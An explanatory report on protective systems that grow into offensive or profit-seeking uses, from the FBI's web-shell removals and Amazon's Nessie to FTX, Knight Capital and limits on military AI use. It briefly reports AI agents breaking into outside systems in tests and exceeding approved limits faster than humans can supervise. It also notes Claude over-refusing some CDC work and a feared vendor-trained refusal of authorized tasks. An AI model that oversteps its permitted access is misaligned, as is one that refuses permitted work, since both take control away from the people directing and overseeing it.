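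The admission confirms that the software could carry secret files to Moscow, but not whether anyone used it to look for them. If Russian hackers misused the software without Kaspersky's help, outsiders were responsible and this was not scope creep. If Kaspersky quietly added search terms for a government, this was serious scope creep, because customers had agreed to a search for malicious code. DHS had already ordered federal agencies to remove the software, whereas Germany's cybersecurity agency, itself a Kaspersky customer, had no evidence of misconduct, according to DW. The German statement helps little, because the Israelis reportedly made their observations from inside Kaspersky's own network. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

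### The FBI's court-approved removals

The FBI openly acted on other people's machines in 2021. Early that year, hackers broke into servers running Microsoft Exchange, an e-mail program, and left behind web shells, small pieces of code that let them return and control the server. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency published a warning on March 10. Many owners removed the web shells, but hundreds remained on American servers at the end of March.

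On April 13 the FBI removed many of the remaining web shells. Agents sent a command through each web shell that would make the server delete only that web shell, according to the law firm Hunton (2021). They kept a copy as evidence. The FBI did not tell the servers' owners beforehand or get their consent, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers*.

The FBI acted under a warrant. A 2016 change to the federal rules of criminal procedure lets one judge approve remote searches of hacked computers in many districts, so prosecutors did not have to apply to a court near each server. The Justice Department announced the operation the same day, released the court papers, and warned that the FBI had not repaired the Exchange software or expelled hackers who had found another way in.

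The removals were an offensive function, although their purpose was to protect the servers' owners. The FBI's permission was unusually easy to check because it covered a described action on a particular kind of malicious code and did not become a standing power to clean private servers. Even a careful warrant does not resolve the objection some owners may have had to federal agents changing their machines without asking.

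### Japan's active cyber defense law

On May 16, 2025, Japan's parliament passed legislation giving the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, a standing power to enter and disable foreign servers used to stage serious cyberattacks. The legislation moved the country from what *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense* calls a passive, reactive approach to one of preempting such attacks.

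The legislators changed the law through two bills that cover different functions. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House*, the main bill covers cooperation with companies and the use of communications data, and sets up an independent oversight commission. The companion bill revises 18 existing laws, including those governing the police and the military, to allow access and neutralization.

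The government needs the commission's approval to obtain communications data without a telecommunications company's consent, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan's Active Cyber Defense Law* (2025). Security Affairs reported that the government also needs approval before neutralizing a server. The monitoring excludes domestic communications and the content of messages, so analysts work from addresses and traffic patterns. This protects privacy but gives them less evidence for deciding whether a server is hostile.

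In an emergency, Japanese officials can neutralize a server first and notify the commission afterwards. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* therefore describes a body that must "approve or review" actions. Prior approval will offer less protection if officials often find cases urgent. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law reported in 2025 that the legislation allowed a year and a half to start neutralization and two and a half years to start using communications data. The power to disable servers was thus due by about November 2026, a year before the monitoring meant to help find them.

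### American companies and counter-hacking

In the United States, a company that breaks into an attacker's computer on its own initiative still risks prosecution. Proposals to allow such "hacking back" have circulated since at least 2013. In March 2026 the Trump administration promised in its cyber strategy to "unleash the private sector" against adversary networks. But National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said companies were not supposed to run offensive campaigns, according to CyberScoop, and The Record reported that another official told Europeans, "That does not mean hack back."

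Five months later the president authorized something similar, under government control. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum of August 12, sets up a program in which vetted American companies may spy on foreign criminal groups' computers and disrupt or destroy them. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from DHS, must review every operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. If a company finds it has exceeded the approved limits, for example by hitting an American computer, it must stop and report it immediately. The government may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

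The program's legal basis is uncertain. It relies on the law enforcement exception in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but no court has tested whether that exception covers a private company acting for the government, according to Hardy's *Missed the Marque* (2026). A separate bill from Senator Mike Lee would license private hackers under Congress's old power to issue letters of marque, which once let shipowners capture enemy vessels. Hardy described the bill in September as going nowhere.

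The program's operating rules were due by October 11. On October 15, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not resolved how to pay companies or protect them from liability.

### Should a defense act outside its network?

A company that blocks an attacker protects only its own network, and the attacker can move on to another company. Disabling the attacker's server may protect all of the intended targets. Uren (2026), in *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea*, supports the new program because ordinary policing has failed against cybercriminals and the government has too few people to disrupt them itself. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* adds that companies could act quickly and at scale against ransomware gangs and online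 scammers.

Speed is a better argument for automatic blocking than for an automatic counterattack. Blocking can protect a network within seconds without using anyone else's machine. The FBI's removals closed hundreds of back doors even though they came more than a month after its public warning. There are exceptions. For example, when a flood of traffic is too large for the victim to absorb, stopping it at the source minutes sooner could matter.

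Critics worry most about hitting the wrong machine. Snowden objected to MonsterMind because attackers can disguise where an attack comes from, so the United States might end up "shooting back at a Russian hospital". Schneier (2026), in *Is "Hackback" Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, similarly argues that private counter-hacking may hit a "zombie", a computer under someone else's control whose owner is also a victim.

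Defenders can sometimes stop an attack without knowing who is behind it. The FBI could delete the web shells without identifying every hacker, and it planned for innocent owners from the start because all the servers belonged to victims. That worked because the action was narrow. Shutting down a whole server is much riskier, since the server may also run a clinic's appointments. The White House's bond would not help the clinic much, because the company forfeits it for breaking the contract, not for causing damage within approved limits.

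A narrow permission guards less well against escalation, which depends on how another government reacts. The law firm Steptoe warns that operations against criminals could intensify attacks by states that work with them. The memorandum excludes only groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, and officials are to assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A gang that takes some orders from a foreign intelligence service could therefore be a permitted target. One critic told CyberScoop that this rewards companies for learning as little as possible about whom they are attacking. CSIS reads the exclusion more broadly, as forbidding action against state-associated groups, and notes that separating them from ordinary criminals could take months of intelligence work.

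The program's main answer to all of these objections is to require written approval for each operation, but this sacrifices much of the speed that supporters want, and companies will be tempted to regain it through automation. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that AI tools could exceed the approved limits faster than people can supervise them, and AI agents had already broken into outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026. A company's duty to stop begins only when it discovers that it has exceeded the limits, and by then an automated tool may have reached many more machines.

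## Trading and pricing programs that outgrew a protective purpose

A faulty trading program can lose a fortune before anyone finds the fault, so US regulators require brokers to build automatic limits into their systems. Many programs that trade shares and set prices also serve a protective purpose. But a small change, sometimes to a single number, can turn a program that protects its owner's money into one that makes money at others' expense.

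### From avoiding losses to seeking gains

Hedging means taking a second position that gains when the first one loses. Suppose a dealer holds $500,000 of shares, and a program sells $500,000 of stock index futures, contracts whose value follows the market. If the shares and futures both fall 4%, the dealer loses $20,000 on the shares and gains $20,000 on the futures. If someone raises the program's target from 100% of the holding to 200%, it sells $1 million of futures. The same fall then earns the dealer $20,000 overall, while a 4% rise costs $20,000. The program still measures the holding, calculates an amount and sends an order, but the dealer is now betting on a fall.

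A loss limit blocks new orders, or sells what an account holds, once losses or exposure reach a set amount. Raising that amount can make the check useless even though the software still runs it, and an exemption lets one account skip the check. Either change can let the account's owner take risks with other people's money.

Online shops also need protection from their own price matching. If a shop matches a rival's price and the rival's program always goes 1% lower, a $25 toaster falls below $18 after 33 rounds. If the shop paid $18 for the toaster, a guard program could stop matching at that price. It could instead raise the price in case the rival follows, which requires predicting whether the rival will. That prediction is also useful when the toaster already sells at a profit, so removing the condition "only if the price is below cost" turns the guard into a general tool for raising prices.

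### Amazon's Nessie

Amazon and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency, disagree about which of these tools Amazon had. They agree that Amazon used a pricing algorithm called Project Nessie and later stopped.

Amazon spokesperson Tim Doyle said the company used Nessie as a safeguard to keep price matching from producing prices "so low that they were unsustainable" (Insurance Journal, 2023). He said the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool and that Amazon had stopped using it several years earlier.

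Amazon seems to have had the problem Doyle described. GeekWire's *FTC targets alleged secret Amazon pricing algorithm Project Nessie in antitrust complaint* quotes a book by the journalist Jason Del Rey, in which Amazon's pricing tool kept cutting prices to match a competitor, which insiders called a "death spiral". That makes it plausible that Nessie was a guard against such spirals, but it doesn't show how Amazon used Nessie. A 2018 Amazon blog post, also quoted by GeekWire, doesn't show this either. It describes Nessie as a system for monitoring "spikes or trends" on the website.

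The FTC's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that Nessie's "sole purpose" was to raise prices. Amazon usually copied other stores' price changes and, as a former executive quoted in the case put it, would "never move first". In the early 2010s, however, it tested raising prices first and found that competitors often matched the increase. The FTC says Amazon then built Nessie to predict, for each product, whether the store with the lowest price would follow a price increase. When that was likely, Amazon raised its own price and kept it up after the other store had followed.

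Some stores took time to follow and others never did, which left Amazon more expensive in the meantime. According to the FTC, Amazon accepted this risk if competitors followed at least 20% of the time. Let q be the probability that a competitor follows, G the extra profit if it does, and L the loss if it does not. An increase pays on average when

q × G > (1 − q) × L

If 20% was Amazon's break-even point, a successful increase earned about four times what a failed one lost.

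The sums in the complaint are large:

- In 2015, Nessie added $363 million to Amazon's profits, although Amazon sold less.
- From 2016 through 2018, it added more than $1 billion, by Amazon's own calculations.
- In 2018 alone, it added $334 million, nearly $57 million of it from books.
- In April 2018, it set the prices of more than 8 million purchased items, which cost customers almost $194 million in total.

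These figures are consistent: $334 million is about a third of the three-year total, and adding 2015 brings the sum above $1.36 billion. They may understate what shoppers overpaid, because extra profit is counted after subtracting the profit lost on sales that higher prices prevented, and it excludes what people overpaid at stores that followed Amazon's price increases.

The FTC alleges that Nessie raised prices on products already selling at a profit. This allegation is the most damaging to Amazon's account, because a program meant to prevent unsustainable prices would have little reason to raise those prices. The FTC also says that in 2017 Amazon expanded its use of Nessie to help close a projected $450 million shortfall in operating profit, which looks like a change of objective, if protection was ever the objective. No early design document is public. Nessie is a protective program that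 outgrew its purpose only if Amazon is right about how the program began and the FTC is right about how Amazon used it.

Even then, the growth would have had the owner's approval. According to the FTC, managers turned Nessie off for the holiday season and for Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale, when the press and shoppers were paying more attention, then turned it back on afterwards. The FTC counts at least eight switches between 2015 and 2019. In January 2017, Amazon allegedly ran Nessie on twice as many products as before the holidays to make up for the pause.

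Amazon stopped running Nessie in 2019, which the FTC attributes to regulatory scrutiny. In January 2022, the head of Amazon's stores, Doug Herrington, asked about turning on "our old friend Nessie, perhaps with some new targeting logic". The FTC says nothing technical prevents Amazon from turning it back on. If so, Nessie was a dormant function at the time of the complaint, whatever its original purpose.

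No court has yet decided which account is true. In September 2024, Judge John Chun of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to dismiss the FTC's claims (*Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate*, 2024). Amazon had argued that the Nessie claim came too late and conflicted with settled precedent. GeekWire confirmed that the claim survived, but a judge has to assume at that stage that the allegations are true. The law firm BCLP calls the Nessie claim the first in over 40 years to survive in federal court under the FTC's "unfair methods of competition" rule without support from another antitrust law (*The FTC and state case against Amazon highlights risks and impacts*). New Jersey and Pennsylvania permanently lost their state-law claims over the price increases in March 2025, Law360 reported.

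The evidence may still change. In July 2026, Chun ordered Amazon to hand over several documents it had withheld as confidential legal advice, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that both sides answered each other's last major pretrial motions on November 25 and that replies are due on December 23. Its figure of $11 billion a year concerns Amazon's wider pricing rules, not Nessie. Chun is scheduled to hear the case without a jury from March 29, 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025), but Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether to keep that date.

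### Alameda's exemption at FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose customers could trade with borrowed money. Its software checked the collateral in each account and, if it fell too low, sold the customer's holdings, a process called liquidation. This protected other customers, because a trader who lost more than they had deposited would leave a debt for someone else to cover.

Liquidation works only if someone will take over the failing positions. Alameda Research, a trading firm that FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried also controlled, often did so. This gave FTX a reason to treat Alameda differently, because if the software liquidated Alameda while it was absorbing other traders' losses, there might be no one left to absorb Alameda's. The argument is reasonable, but it justifies only a modest allowance with a fixed limit.

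At Bankman-Fried's fraud trial in October 2023, FTX's co-founder Gary Wang described a much broader privilege. FTX's engineers added a setting, "allow negative", that let Alameda's balance fall below zero, and Alameda was exempt from the automatic liquidation that other customers faced. Prosecutors dated the code change to July 31, 2019, the same day Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's".

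Alameda also had a credit limit, which Wang testified he raised on Bankman-Fried's instructions from a few million dollars to $1 billion, and eventually to $65 billion. That was several times what FTX owed all its customers when it collapsed in November 2022, so Alameda could hardly ever exceed it. By then, Alameda had taken roughly $8 billion of customers' money that it could not pay back.

Wang had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, which gave him a reason to blame Bankman-Fried, but the jury didn't have to take his word that the exemption existed, because it could see the code. Bankman-Fried's knowledge of the exemption was more contested. He testified that a software fault had nearly liquidated Alameda by mistake in 2020, and that he had asked for a safeguard without learning the details. The code was changed in 2019, which fits poorly with that explanation. The jury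 convicted him in November 2023.

FTX's liquidation software continued to protect the exchange against every ordinary customer, but exempting one account defeated its purpose, because that account could draw on everyone else's deposits. The result plainly met the definition of offensive, since the money belonged to other people. FTX's executives approved the exemption, but the customers it exposed did not know about it.

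### Knight Capital's dormant function

Knight Capital's losses on August 1, 2012, came from a function that nobody meant to use. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, described what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, received customers' orders ("parent" orders) and split them into smaller "child" orders that it sent to exchanges. Power Peg, an old function in the router, also split orders this way. It counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was full.

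Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, its engineers moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, which disconnected it from Power Peg. They did not test Power Peg again. (European rules now require firms to re-test trading algorithms after substantial changes.)

In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The engineers reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg so that "yes" would activate only the new code. Starting July 27, they installed the new code on eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

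At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began sending e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight's staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on the e-mails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a working counter. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS. While looking for the fault, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made the problem much worse, because those servers still contained Power Peg and incoming orders now activated it there too.

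SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy, and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it had sold without owning. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Some other investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones.

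Knight's case shows how dangerous a dormant function can be, even one its owner once approved. It is not an example of a protective program turning to attack, because Power Peg's job was to fill orders. Power Peg's only protective part was the counter, which Knight had disabled seven years earlier. To find the problem, an auditor would have had to inspect what was installed on each server, because a list of the functions Knight intended to run would not have included Power Peg.

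### What Rule 15c3-5 required

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to contain this kind of failure. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves.

The rule requires checks before an order reaches the market. One set must block orders that would put a customer or the broker over a preset limit on total credit or capital. Another must block orders that look like mistakes, such as apparent duplicates or orders with an unreasonable price or size. Brokers also need controls to help them comply with other regulations. They must keep a written description of their controls and review them at least once a year, and their chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

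Knight had several checks in the systems that handled orders before SMARS, but too few on the orders SMARS sent out. Comparing the orders SMARS sent with those it received could have exposed the fault almost at once. Knight also capped order prices at 9.5% away from the best price available when SMARS received the order. But the cap did not apply to orders like the 212, which had arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

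The exposure limits had a similar weakness. Many of the unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Its main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades were made. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the large position growing when the market opened, but could not quickly tell where it came from.

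Knight could have built an automatic stop, since it already had one that halted some trading strategies when they lost too much. In its compliance reviews, Knight mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS failed. The previous October, one of its trading desks had accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not ask whether others could also send out mistaken orders.

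The chief executive's certificate was also defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC found that this was a drafting error nobody had noticed. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

### What an exposure limit would have saved

A rough calculation shows how much difference a hard limit could have made. The unwanted positions came to $3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion, counting shares owned and shares owed together. The $460 million loss was about 6.9% of that. If losses rise in proportion to the position, then

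loss ≈ limit × 0.069

and if the position grew steadily over 45 minutes, it grew by about $148 million a minute. The table compares the $2 million limit that Knight had written down with a much looser limit of $500 million.

| Hard limit on total position | Time until orders stop | Approximate loss | Approximate saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | under 1 second | $140,000 | nearly all of the $460 million |
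| $500 million | 3.4 minutes | $35 million | $425 million |
| None (what happened) | 45 minutes | $460 million | none |

The position probably did not grow steadily, because removing the new code started Power Peg on more servers. This affects the estimated times more than the estimated losses, which depend on the size of the position when trading stops. The loss estimates may be too high, since a small position is usually cheaper to unwind than one large enough to move the market.

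On the other hand, trading might exceed a real limit before the limit stopped it. At this pace, orders worth about $2.5 million would go out every second, so a limit that counted only completed trades could miss several million dollars in outstanding orders. Where Knight had position limits, they did not count outstanding orders either.

A tight limit can also interrupt trading when nothing is wrong. The account with the $2 million limit held positions from several sources, so one unusual but legitimate trade could have halted the router and delayed customers' orders. A broker might therefore prefer the $500 million limit, which would still have prevented more than 90% of the loss.

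Exposure limits work even when nobody knows which function is running, so they are especially useful against dormant code. They do little to stop a program that profits at other people's expense. According to the FTC, Nessie made Amazon hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so a limit on Amazon's losses would never have stopped it. Detecting that kind of change requires a record of the program's objective and the products it may reprice, checked by someone outside the team that profits.

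## Wider permission for an unchanged system

At FTX and Knight Capital, someone had to change code before a program could do new kinds of damage. An AI model can gain permitted actions without a code change, because many limits on its use exist only in documents. On January 10, 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, deleted "military and warfare" from the list of uses its policy prohibited. The deletion did not change its models, but it let armed forces use them for anything the remaining rules allowed.

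### Who can change the limits

When a company supplies an AI model to a military, the limits on its use sit in four places:

| Limit | Who can change it | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's usage policy, a list of prohibited uses | The provider alone | Yes, if it is public and someone kept the old version |
| The contract | Both sides together | Usually only if one side publishes it or a lawsuit brings it out |
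| Safeguards: training that makes the model refuse, and filters that check requests | The provider, or whoever runs the filters | Rarely |
| The customer's own rules, from department-wide directives to mission orders | The customer alone | Often for directives, seldom for orders |

A soldier may use the model for a task only if both the vendor's terms and the military's rules allow it. Suppose both allow translating intercepted messages and suggesting targets, but only the military allows attacking targets without a human decision. Soldiers then may not use the model for those attacks. If the vendor agrees to "any lawful use", soldiers may use the model for any lawful task the military's rules allow, and the military can permit more lawful uses without asking the vendor.

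Safeguards limit what the model will do, whatever the documents permit. They can also hinder legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

A written limit with no technical safeguard depends on the customer's cooperation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

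### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its analysts could not watch all the video drones recorded. Maven's software labeled vehicles, buildings and people in the footage. Google supplied some of the technology, and said in 2018 that the technology flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only". Thousands of Google employees objected anyway. In June 2018, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

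Other companies, including Palantir, continued work on Maven, which grew into a system that combines many kinds of intelligence. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, an official at US Central Command, told Bloomberg that the software had helped find targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. Moore said people checked the software's output at every step.

Maven was built for analysis rather than defense, so it is not a case of a defensive system turning offensive, and its founding memorandum already tied it to the military campaign against the Islamic State. Its software also changed a great deal in seven years, so it is hard to tell how much its role grew through upgrades and how much through orders. But using its labels to choose targets did not in itself require an upgrade, because the label on a truck is the same whether an analyst puts the truck in a report or an officer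 puts it on a target list. Google's assurance about "non-offensive uses" was therefore about how the labels would be used, which only the Pentagon controlled.

### OpenAI and Google rewrite their policies

OpenAI's old policy prohibited "weapons development" as well as "military and warfare". The January 2024 version still prohibited using its services to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI said the rewrite was meant to make the policy clearer, and that it wanted to allow national security work such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

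In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, an American weapons maker, on systems that detect and stop attacking drones. OpenAI said the work was consistent with its policy because the technology would protect people and was not meant to harm others. Shooting down an incoming drone is a defensive function, so the distinction is fair. Still, the new policy required someone to decide which military work counts as harmful, and OpenAI made that decision itself. The old ban on military use would have ruled out the work without any such decision.

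Google dropped its weapons pledge on February 4, 2025. Two of its executives argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Google had made the pledge voluntarily, so it needed nobody's consent to withdraw it.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Anthropic had supplied Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies since 2024. By January 2026, its policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the policy had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

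In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, relying on press reports, traces the demand to Anthropic's inquiry about the military's use of Claude, apparently in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The court's account puts the demand earlier, so the inquiry may have made the dispute worse but probably did not start it.

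On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all vendors. In a memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he directed the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

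Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic did not agree by then, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. Hegseth might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

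More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude. It formalized the designation on March 3 under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts on March 9.

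The courts reached opposite results. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had applied a law about sabotage by adversaries too broadly. The court noted that the official whose memorandum called Anthropic an unacceptable threat had e-mailed Amodei two days later saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

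The federal appeals court in Washington, which was considering the other statute, had refused in April to suspend the designation during the case. In its order, the court wrote that a refusal by Anthropic had prompted the designation (*D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorized work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

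That fear is hard to justify for a model already in use. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, according to evidence that the government did not rebut in California. The fear is easier to understand for the next version, because Anthropic trains each replacement and could train it to refuse more. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it, so they would probably notice a change that caused many refusals, though one that affected only rare situations would be harder to find.

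The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and exclude it from defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

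### OpenAI's terms of 2026

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI has three "red lines" for military work: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two closely resemble limits Anthropic had wanted and the Pentagon had rejected. Yet the contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes".

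OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* explains how the company reconciles these terms. OpenAI is "confident" that its models cannot power autonomous weapons because of existing law and policy, the contract's language, and technical controls. The models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field, and OpenAI checks how the military uses them with filters that it can update. OpenAI argues that this approach gives better protection than the usage policies other companies rely on. The California court's findings about Anthropic's unenforceable policy support that argument.

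The contract's language is weaker than the red lines. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. *Perfectly Transparent* quotes OpenAI as saying that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. This matters because the Pentagon writes its own policy and could otherwise relax the limit by itself. If the wording does fix the current standards in place, it is a real constraint, though OpenAI would still have to detect a violation and be willing to confront a major customer. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memorandum, but he was writing about a competitor on the day it took over his company's role.

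After public criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced additional terms to the company's agreement with the Pentagon on March 2. The Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services, according to The Intercept (2026). The two sides tightened the agreement within days and could loosen it as quickly.

In an earlier negotiation, the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI says the signed version of the $200 million contract did not include the phrase, according to *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (Direct Message News, 2026). The request still suggests that the Pentagon wanted the models themselves to refuse less. A model that refuses less can do more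 for its users even if every written policy stays the same.

### The contract provisions of NSPM-11

On June 5 Trump set contract policy for all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company is able to do any of the following to an AI system their personnel depend on:

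- prevent its use
- disable or degrade it
- materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval

As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year but must report them to two White House advisers within 30 days.

The law firm Crowell & Moring reads this as an order to drop companies "that wish to limit how the government uses their products" (Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026)). The text is less clear, because it does not contain the phrase "any lawful use" and it targets a company's *capability* to prevent use. Anthropic's written prohibitions gave it no such capability, but OpenAI's filters might give OpenAI one if they can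 block a request. The government could reply that it approved those filters when it signed the contract, but the text leaves open whether its approval excuses blocking or only modifications.

The provision on modifications protects the government against unannounced changes by a vendor, a safeguard any customer might reasonably want. The memorandum gives vendors no matching right to learn when the government starts using a model for a new purpose.

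### Should a vendor be able to limit a government?

Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but they can't remove a software company's executives. Raytheon does not decide which ships the Navy may attack with an SM-6 missile, and few people would want it to. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a vendor's power to withhold or alter important technology is a risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage.

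The Pentagon also said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two prohibitions only if officials called the company in real time. Having to call would be a serious problem during an attack. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei had said that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon.

Anthropic's case for prohibiting autonomous weapons was largely that Claude was not reliable enough. This resembles a manufacturer's warning that a product is unfit for some purpose, and the manufacturer may well know more about that than the customer. Its case for prohibiting mass surveillance was that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. That may be true, but elected legislators should decide what the law forbids, so the government's argument is stronger here.

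Leaving the decision to the law works only if the law contains a limit. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* points out that general laws on armed force still apply, but that apparently only Pentagon policy regulates autonomous weapons specifically. NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite that policy, Directive 3000.09. A limit does not bind a customer that can remove it at will, even if the customer currently follows it.

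Congress could set a firmer rule. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules requiring that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". But *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that the draft's passage was uncertain and that it was less specific about domestic surveillance than several competing bills.

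Until then, a vendor can refuse to sell and the Pentagon can buy elsewhere. The California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its vendors, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it replace Claude. This leaves both sides free to choose, but it means a vendor's limits have little lasting effect. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

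### What outsiders could have seen

Journalists compared OpenAI's and Google's public policies with earlier versions and noticed the changes within days. Hegseth's January memorandum and the main text of NSPM-11 are also public. But NSPM-11 calls for a classified annex as well, and does not require agencies to publish the exceptions they grant. A company could therefore keep or lose a restriction without the public finding out.

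Contracts are harder to follow. The Intercept had to sue for the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), and the request for "minimal refusal rates" became public more than a year after the Pentagon awarded OpenAI the contract. Much of the detail about Anthropic's military terms is public because the company went to court.

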